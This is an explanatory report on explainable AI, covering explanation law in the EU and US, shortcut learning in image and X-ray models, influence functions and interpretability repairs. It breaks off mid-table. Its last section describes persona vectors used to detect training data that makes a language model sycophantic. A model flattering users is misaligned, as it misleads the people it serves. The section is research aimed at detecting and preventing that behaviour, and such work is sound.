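*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, statistically combines the results of many experiments. It compares explained AI advice with no AI, using data on 4,589 participants, and with unexplained advice, using data on 7,706. On average, people performed better with explained advice than unaided. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. If officers are right 70% of the time alone and 78% of the time with a prediction,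 whether or not it is explained, explained advice will look eight percentage points better than no advice even though the explanation added nothing.

Haag (2025), an earlier version that also examined attributions, counterfactuals and examples as separate types of explanation, concluded that explained advice improved performance in classification tasks, but that the explanations themselves were not the decisive reason. It also found that the effect varied with a study's risk of bias. People seem to benefit mainly from the advice itself. An organisation that expects the explanations to add something should test that on its own staff and decisions, with a comparison group that sees the same predictions without explanations.

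Nearly all of these experiments measure how well people decide with an AI's help, so they don't show that explanations are worthless to the person affected by a decision. OQ, the German consumer whom the lender refused, was instead trying to find out whether her file contained false entries. A study could test whether explanations help with that by planting errors in people's files and counting how many they find and get corrected.

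### Who is reading

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) argues that people need different explanations of a system because they have different roles in relation to it. The paper distinguishes six roles, which apply to a bank as follows.

| Role | At the bank | What an account could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The team that built the model | Finding and repairing faults |
| Operator | The clerk who enters the application and receives the score | Entering data correctly and noticing odd results |
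| Executor | The officer who decides on the loan | Knowing when to overrule the score |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Contesting the refusal or succeeding next time |
| Data-subject | A past borrower whose records trained the model | Knowing how the bank used her data |
| Examiner | An auditor or regulator | Checking the model against the law |

One person can have several roles. An applicant who repaid an earlier loan at the same bank may be both a decision-subject and a data-subject, and an explanation of her refusal wouldn't cover how the bank used her old records. A single experiment also can't establish that a method of explanation "works" for every role. A result about executors, like that of Bansal and colleagues, is weak evidence of whether the method helps creators find a fault.

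People in the same role also differ. Broniatowski's report for NIST reviews psychological evidence that people vary systematically in whether they prefer to decide from detailed explanations or from a less precise gist. Personality and skills such as numeracy affect how well someone can work out what a precise explanation means. He concludes that designers should adapt a system's output to different kinds of users.

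There is less evidence that such tailoring improves decisions. The loan study that tested counterfactuals also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't, and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort. A user study described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* likewise found no significant difference in performance between people given a lot of information and people given little. Roles seem a safer basis than personality for choosing an explanation, because a bank knows whether someone is an applicant or an auditor but usually doesn't know whether they enjoy effortful thinking.

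### The right to an explanation in Europe

The law usually assigns duties by role too. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a decision-subject can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects her. In OQ's case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a scoring company can owe this duty even when the lender sends the refusal.

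The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) decided what that information has to include. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK, the customer who could not get a €10 phone contract, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019. A second Austrian court later appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

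The Court of Justice relied on the purpose of the right, which is to let a person understand the reasons for an automated decision so that she can give her view of it or contest it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise, easily understood form, so that she can tell which of her data it used. This duty applies even when the model is complicated.

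The right to an explanation that the Court describes mainly requires explainability, as this report uses the term, because the explanation must help one person follow one result. It also has something in common with interpretability, because it covers how the mechanism works as well as its result. The explanation must be in plain language, but it does not have to tell the applicant what each part of a neural network represents.

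The words "actually applied" also rule out a merely plausible account. If the referring court confirms that the result CK received differed from the one the phone company used, Dun & Bradstreet must explain why. A lender that refused someone because of her postcode could not meet this standard by citing missed payments that its model did not use.

OQ's suspicion about false entries falls under a different part of the same article. The Court pointed out that people can check whether their personal data are correct through the general right of access to those data, not through the right to information about the logic. Someone who suspects an error should ask for both the data and the information about the logic.

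### Testing a loan refusal

The hypothetical lender refused an applicant with high debt and a short credit history because it rated her risk at 70, above its limit of 40. No court has ruled on such a case, but the judgment gives a fair idea of which explanations would be enough.

| What the lender tells her | Probably enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We gave your data equal weighting." | No | It does not show how her data led to the result |
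| The weights are 10, 20, 10 and 30 | No | She can't connect the numbers with her file |
| Everyone starts at 10. High debt adds 20, a short history adds 10, and having both adds 30 more. You have both, so your risk is 70. | Yes | It is short, and it shows which data counted and how |
| "We would have approved you without the high debt, or with a longer credit history." | Yes | The Court suggested this kind of explanation |
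| The source code | No | She would have to work out the reasons herself |

A list of weights can be the core of a sufficient explanation if the model is small and the lender also explains the weights in words and includes the applicant's own data. For a model with thousands of parameters, explaining the weights in words would not help, because the list would still be neither concise nor intelligible.

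A counterfactual is the most promising explanation for such a model. The Court wrote that the Austrian court *could* find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This wording leaves the decision to national courts, but it seems to require more than saying that debt mattered. "With £4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" is therefore a safer explanation than "Your debt was too high." A counterfactual about debt alone could still leave the applicant unaware that the lender had used the length of her credit history, so a careful lender would also list the data it used.

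European data-protection law does not require lenders to use readable models, since a lender can find a counterfactual without understanding its model's internals. However, a lender with a readable model will find it easier to show that its explanation is true.

Source code is more useful to a court than to the applicant. A company that claims the required information contains trade secrets must still disclose it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that a national law can't generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. The authority or court may thus be able to read the formula and check whether the short explanation given to the applicant is correct.

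### The AI Act's two articles

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 13*, published online by the European Commission, requires a system's provider to make it transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, the data used to train it.

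Article 13 uses "interpret" in roughly NIST's sense, since the bank has to know what a score means for a lending decision. It doesn't require an explanation of the system's internals in words the bank understands. A separate requirement is closer to explainability, but it applies only "where applicable": the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

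The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This is explainability, but the explanation must also cover the people and procedures around the model. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. It should therefore matter most when a loan officer uses a score to help make the decision, since the GDPR's right is limited to decisions made by automated means alone. A bank that buys a system with no means of explaining its output would still have to give the applicant this explanation.

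Neither article helps applicants yet. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules. Those rules, including Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

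The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. While lawmakers were still discussing the proposal, the Commission explained in slides circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. This reasoning still holds because the final regulation postpones the same rules.

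Systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank could therefore keep using an unchanged 2026 scoring system after December 2027 without owing applicants an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

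### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons when they deny credit. A lender's statement must be specific and give the principal reasons, so it can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to that score and the key factors that lowered it.

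This duty to explain is narrow. The commentary says that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "high debt" and "short credit history" could be a complete statement. The applicant would not learn that fixing either one would have been enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. The Bureau withdrew many of its older guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not that guidance.

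A lender also has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. Under the commentary, it may compare a refused applicant either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose most of the invented lender's applicants have long credit histories and no problem with debt, while those who only just pass have long histories but high debt. The refused applicant does badly on both factors compared with all applicants, but only on the length of her credit history compared with those who only just passed. A notice based on the second comparison would leave out her debt, the factor she could probably change sooner.

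## Finding inadequate training data by retracing decisions

A refusal notice that cites a short credit history may correctly report how the lender's model reached its decision, even though the model gave that history too much weight. Suppose most of the lender's past borrowers with short histories took out their loans just before a recession, and many then lost their jobs. The model would learn to associate short histories with default, even though the recession caused many of the defaults. An analyst who retraces many refusals may notice that short histories count for more than any loan officer would expect, and check the training data.

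Training data are inadequate when a model can fit them well and still make bad decisions in the cases it is meant for. Data can be inadequate in several ways, and each can leave evidence in the model's decisions.

| Fault in the data | Invented example from lending | What retraced decisions may show |
|---|---|---|
| A group or situation is missing | The records include no self-employed borrowers | Refusals of self-employed applicants depend on facts that make sense only for employees, such as months in the present job |
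| A shortcut is present | One branch handled only problem loans and put a stamp on its forms | The stamp counts towards refusal after refusal, including the correct ones |
| Labels are wrong | A clerk entered loans repaid early as defaults | The model refuses good applicants who resemble borrowers with the wrong label |
| A relevant fact is absent | Parents guaranteed most loans to young borrowers, but the files don't mention it | Being young lowers the estimated risk |

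*Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) gives medical examples of the first two. A model trained on tissue slides stained at one laboratory may do worse on slides from another, because its training data didn't include that laboratory's staining. Researchers also found that a melanoma recognition model's predictions were associated with the marks surgeons draw on skin.

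One dataset can have several faults at once. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show a tube. A model can learn to look for the tube, and training won't correct this if the data includes few untreated patients. Such a model would be least useful in an emergency department, where patients don't have a tube yet.

### Why a good test score is not enough

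Developers usually hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but the held-out examples have the same faults as the rest of the data.

Suppose a collection contains 50 pictures of wolves, all on snow, and 50 of dogs, none on snow. The developer trains a model on 80 of the pictures and tests it on the other 20. A model that detects only snow will score 100% on the test, because the wolves there are on snow too, but 0% on wolves without snow. Testing on 2,000 more pictures from the same source would not reveal the problem.

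The program for sorting newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, which relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", had this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version on the same data with many of the misleading words removed. They tested both versions on held-out messages and on web pages about the same two subjects.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
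|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The web pages were split evenly between the two subjects, so the original program did little better than guessing. A developer who relied on the held-out messages would have chosen it anyway. Testing on the web pages reveals the problem, but the developer can't tell from the low score alone which words to remove.

### From a suspicious decision to a repair

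An analyst who wants to trace such a fault back to the data can proceed as follows.

1. Choose decisions to examine. They should include correct ones, because a shortcut mostly gives correct answers on the collection it came from.
2. Retrace each decision with a suitable method, such as LIME or a saliency map.
3. Group the decisions that have the same grounds, and look for grounds that an expert would reject.
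4. Check the suspected pattern. Count how often it occurs with each label in the training data, then add it to some inputs, remove it from others and see whether the model's output changes.
5. Repair the data. Depending on the fault, this may mean removing the pattern, correcting labels, collecting the missing cases or recording the missing fact.
6. Retrain the model, test it on data from a different source and retrace some of its new decisions, since it may have found another shortcut.

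People without technical training can do some of this work. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion, showed them explanations from the original newsgroup program and asked which words it should ignore. After three rounds of marking words and retraining, the programs did much better on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen. Taking a program through all three rounds took under 11 minutes in total. With the better of two ways of choosing examples, participants removed about 200 words on average.

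In the repair step, collecting more data does not necessarily help against shortcuts, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes. Another thousand images of wolves on snow would only strengthen the model's association between wolves and snow, so the developer needs images of wolves without snow and dogs on snow.

### A husky in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad model to see whether people would notice the fault. The model learned to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

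The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The classifier was right about eight of the photographs and wrong about a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had most influenced each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
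|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the task was fairly easy. Snow is easy to see and name, the two mistakes already pointed to it, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

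*LIMEtree* (2020) casts doubt on the explanation of the husky photograph. LIME "removes" a patch by filling it with the patch's average colour, which for snow is off-white. The altered copy still seems to have snow in it, so the test may not accurately measure how much the snow mattered. For this reason, the fourth step above should include a change that really removes the suspected pattern, such as replacing the snow with grass. The model's predictions on the other 60 photographs are still separate evidence that it relied on snow.

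### The horses with a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) identified an accidental fault in a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

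The researchers compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier. Both were accurate on held-out photographs of horses. To retrace the decisions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and divides it among the units in each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_i z_{ij}}\,R_j$$

*R* is a unit's relevance, meaning its share of the score, and *z*<sub>ij</sub> is what unit *i* contributed to the later unit *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and received 3 from one earlier unit and 1 from another, its relevance is divided between them as 7.5 and 2.5.

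The resulting map highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. The tag was distinctive of horse pictures and appeared on about a fifth of them. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier could no longer recognise the horse, while the network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

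Examining maps one by one takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them, which they call spectral relevance analysis. A program makes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and sorts them into clusters. A person then looks at a few clusters instead of thousands of maps. For the older classifier's horse pictures, there were four:

- a horse and rider
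- a tag on an upright picture
- a tag on a wide picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of riding

The program can't determine which of these grounds are acceptable. Hurdles do appear alongside horses, but a classifier that relies on them may detect a horse on an empty course.

The grouping also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network could process only square photographs, so software filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes the added border was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. The fault came from how the software prepared the photographs, so an analyst who looked only at the originals would not have found it.

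### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Shortcuts matter more in medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

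The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. This suggests that much of the combined figure came from telling the two institutions apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by institution, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

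Part of that difference may come from the labels. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, but the labelling program there also counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned possible pneumonia. This could have made the hospitals' recorded pneumonia rates differ even if their patients had been identical.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, and only the share of cases from each institution varied.

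| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Training on the balanced set produced the worst result on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and the best on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the institution as a shortcut, which no longer helped once the data were balanced.

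A separate network could identify the institution for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Maps of its decisions highlighted a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Removing the marker would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the picture also revealed the institution. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% confidence. When a shortcut covers most of the picture, a map may make it look as though the network is relying on the lungs.

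DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied data with an even greater imbalance. Early in the pandemic, developers of COVID-19 detection systems had often taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt one such dataset, with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources, even one unrelated to the disease, would predict the label perfectly.

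Networks trained on these data lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the markers affected the predictions by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap raised the negative X-ray's estimated odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million and lowered the positive one's by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect. This is good evidence that the networks relied on the markers, because the swap could have shown that the maps were wrong.

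DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray passed through the body from front to back, about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If one of these features is associated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, the network can use it and still pass the test. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

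Some shortcuts are easier to find in the training data than in a model's decisions. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one suspected property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the property is available as a shortcut. The method found that both sharpness and contrast were available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A positive result doesn't prove that a particular diagnostic model uses the shortcut, and the developer has to suspect a property before testing for it.

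### Tracing a decision to its training examples

Training-data attribution traces a decision back to the examples the model learned from, while saliency maps trace it to the input. The direct method is to delete one old loan from the training records, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes. Repeating this for every loan would mean training thousands of models, so influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017.

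For a model trained on *n* examples, the estimated change in its output *f* for a new case *x*, if training example *z* had been absent, is

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(x)^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

*L*(*z*) is the model's error on the training example, and ∇*L*(*z*) lists how quickly that error changes with each parameter. *H* describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters. Together, ∇*L*(*z*) and *H* determine how the parameters would shift without the example. Where the curve is flat, removing one example can shift the parameters a long way. ∇*f*(*x*) then converts the shift into a change in the new case's output. Koh and Liang mostly applied the formula to the error on the new case instead of the output, but the reasoning is the same.

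A very small model shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose a lender has ten past borrowers like the applicant, five of whom defaulted, and uses their default rate as her risk, which is then 50, above the limit of 40. If the error is half the squared difference between the risk and the outcome (0 or 100), both *H* and ∇*f* equal 1, and ∇*L* for a defaulter is 50 − 100 = −50. Removing one defaulter should therefore change the risk by −50/10 = −5, to 45. Recalculating from the other nine borrowers gives 44.4. If a clerk recorded that default by mistake, correcting the label would lower the risk to 40, and the applicant would get her loan.

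The same calculation can help find wrong labels before anyone complains. The analyst estimates how much larger the model's error on each training example would be if the model had not been trained on that example. A mislabelled example often gets a high value, because it contradicts similar examples and the model can fit it only by memorising it. Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter's training emails after reversing 10% of the labels. Checking the emails from the highest value to the lowest uncovered the reversed labels faster than checking them at random.

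Koh and Liang also used influence functions to trace a model's errors to missing training data. From the records of about 20,000 hospital patients, they removed those of 20 young children who had not been readmitted. This left four young children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the resulting model made wrong predictions for many children. For one such child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. An analyst who saw this would soon check whether the training data was missing other children.

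Shortcuts are harder to find this way. If 50 training pictures show wolves on snow, deleting one barely changes the model, because it still learns to associate snow with wolves from the other 49. The analyst has to notice what the most influential pictures have in common.

For large language models, the size of *H* is a further problem. It has one row and one column for each parameter, so a model with a billion parameters needs a table of 10<sup>18</sup> numbers. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used an approximation to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. In work presented in 2025, a Google team searched the whole training text of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 160 billion words and word pieces. The passages that most influenced a factual answer often didn't state the fact, and an older keyword search was better at finding passages that did. The passages that best support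 an answer may therefore differ from those that led the model to give it.

The estimates are also disputed. Zhe Li and co-authors tested influence functions on language models in 2024 and found that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because of the approximations. Barez and colleagues still treat computing time and memory as bottlenecks in their 2026 survey. They also cover alternatives, including TRAK, which draws on several trained models, and TracIn, which uses copies of the model saved during training.

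OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids these estimates. It searches the training text for passages that match a model's output word for word and returns them within seconds. A match shows only that the model could have copied the words, and the tool misses anything the model learned from differently worded text. It also depends on the Institute's unusual decision to publish its training data. A bank that uses a commercial model usually can't search that model's training data.

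### Faults that nobody suspected

In the published successes, someone recognised a fault from an explanation. To measure how often people would miss one, researchers have to plant faults.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) planted several bugs, two of them in the training data. In one, the background of a picture indicated its label. In the other, some training pictures had the wrong label. Attribution methods revealed that the model relied on the background, but could not conclusively separate mislabelled examples from normal ones. That is understandable, since an attribution map may highlight the dog in a picture whether the label is right or wrong.

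The team also asked 54 people to use attributions to judge whether models that classified dogs were fit for use. The participants relied mainly on whether the predictions were right. This is a serious weakness when looking for shortcuts, because a model with a shortcut gives right predictions on the data at hand. In an earlier experiment for the paper that introduced TCAV, people used saliency maps to judge whether a network relied more on a picture or on a caption written in it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

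The 2020 tests checked for a background that the experimenters already knew about. Adebayo and co-authors' *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines the harder case where the user doesn't know what to look for. The researchers planted signals such as a tag or a blurred background, confirmed that the models relied on them, and compared the explanations with those from models trained on clean data. They tested attributions, concept-based methods like TCAV, and rankings of training examples.

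All three methods were ineffective when the signal was unknown, and blur was especially hard to detect. A saliency map can highlight a tag but not blur, which isn't confined to one part of the picture. TCAV can test for blur only if someone thinks to collect blurred pictures. Attributions also appeared to show that models relied on a planted signal when they did not, so a developer who trusted them could waste weeks repairing sound data.

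These results are consistent with the horse and X-ray cases, which the paper cites as evidence that explanations can identify shortcuts. Tags and markers are visible and small, and they look out of place when highlighted. But those cases can't show how often people examined explanations of a faulty model and noticed nothing, because such failures rarely become known.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that, on a model with a known shortcut, a variant of integrated gradients that did better on tests of faithfulness was also better at exposing the shortcut. This helps a developer choose between methods, but it doesn't show whether she would recognise a shortcut she had not expected.

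*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds more directly to the 2022 findings. It argues that the earlier measures are hard to compare across kinds of explanation, and instead measures how much information an explanation contains about whether a model relies on a shortcut. Explanations often contained a lot of this information, but in forms that people could not easily perceive. A program that compares thousands of explanations might therefore detect a fault that a person looking at ten would miss, as clustering did with the aeroplane maps.

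## Finding inadequate training data by reading internals

A developer can also look for faults in the training data without examining any particular decision. She reads a description of the model, finds a part that an expert would reject, and asks what in the data could have produced it. For example, if a lender's model contained a curve on which the risk of default fell as late payments rose, she would know that something was wrong.

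### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and return to its data twenty years later. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one parameter for each input variable.

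The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but it produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

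The data would be inadequate even if every entry in the records were correct. A hospital deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs to know what would happen without intensive care, but the records contained almost no asthmatics who went without it. A model trained on these records might advise sending the patient home, without the treatment that made asthmatics' risk look low. Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatics among them had received the same care.

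The networks had learned from the same patients, so the team assumed they had also learned that asthma was protective. The team could have corrected this by removing the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received intensive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma was protective, but the team could see the parameter responsible and change it.

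For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the original project, about 11% of whom had died. The model has a graph for each of 46 input variables and for ten pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.843 for logistic regression and the 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had recognised these last two patterns in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana (2022) adds a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. The decision to reject the networks looks sound, because repairing only the asthma problem would have left several similar ones in place.

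### What editing the curve repairs

The additive model converts a patient's total score *s*, which is the sum of her scores on the graphs and a baseline, into a probability of death:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Because asthma has its own graph, a hospital can change that graph and leave the others alone. Suppose that a patient's other scores and the baseline add up to −2.2, and that the model learned a score of −0.5 for asthma. (These numbers are invented.)

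| Score for asthma | Total | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.7 | 6% |
| 0, with the graph removed | −2.2 | 10% |
| +0.5, redrawn by an expert | −1.7 | 15% |

Either edit stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but neither gives the patient's true risk. Removing the graph makes the model ignore asthma, although asthmatics who don't go to hospital are at much higher risk than other patients. The +0.5 used in the other edit is an expert's estimate. To measure the true figure, hospitals would have to withhold care from some asthmatics and count the deaths, and Caruana notes in his 2017 slides that collecting such data would be unethical.

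The edit may also be incomplete. The records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are likely to be correlated with asthma, so their graphs may contain part of the same effect. Deleting the asthma variable and retraining could make this worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable changes the graphs of correlated variables. The new model might therefore lower the predicted risk for patients who wheeze.

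A hospital can't judge the edit by testing the edited model on past patients. Their outcomes reflect the care they received, so the edited model will probably look slightly less accurate than the original.

Whether the data are inadequate depends on what the model is for. In his 2022 slides, Caruana calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

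### Unwanted concepts in networks

A neural network has no graph for each variable, so the analyst needs another way to describe it. TCAV tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects a class of outputs. Kim and colleagues applied it to two widely used image networks, neither trained to recognise gender or race, and found unwanted associations. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and the tests confirmed an earlier finding that ping-pong balls were associated with people of one race.

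The training photographs are the likely cause. If women wear most of the aprons in them, a network can improve its predictions by using signs of gender. TCAV can't confirm this because it examines the network, not the photographs, so someone still has to count how many of the people wearing aprons are women.

Unlike TCAV, sparse autoencoders don't require the analyst to choose a concept in advance. In 2024 Samuel Marks and co-authors used them to repair a classifier that labelled short biographies as a professor's or a nurse's. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender alone. The researchers estimated which features of the underlying language model most affected the classifier, inspected each one, and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as features for gendered words. They then tested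 the classifier on biographies in which profession and gender were unrelated.

| Classifier | Correct about profession | Output matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Irrelevant features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Retrained with those features off | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The repaired classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data, and the researchers repaired it without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. This would be useful to a developer who can't collect the missing cases. But the researchers had created the fault themselves, and features for gendered words are easy to name and reject. The repair also leaves the data unchanged, so the next developer who trains on them will have the same problem.

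### Screening training examples with a persona vector

Researchers can use a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to an unwanted trait to search the training data. In 2025 Runjin Chen and co-authors called such directions persona vectors. They calculated each vector by comparing a language model's average activations when its replies showed a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering the user), with its average activations when its replies did not. They then used the vectors to predict which training examples would shift the model towards the trait.

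Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the score of a training example as

$$\text{score} = v^{T}\bigl[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr]$$

*v* is the persona vector, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply in the training data, and *y′* is the reply the model would already give. The function *a* gives the model's activations for a prompt and reply. Here is how two training examples for a bank's chatbot might compare, using invented numbers.

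| Reply in the training data | Sycophancy of that reply | Sycophancy of the model's own reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a hopeless business plan | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
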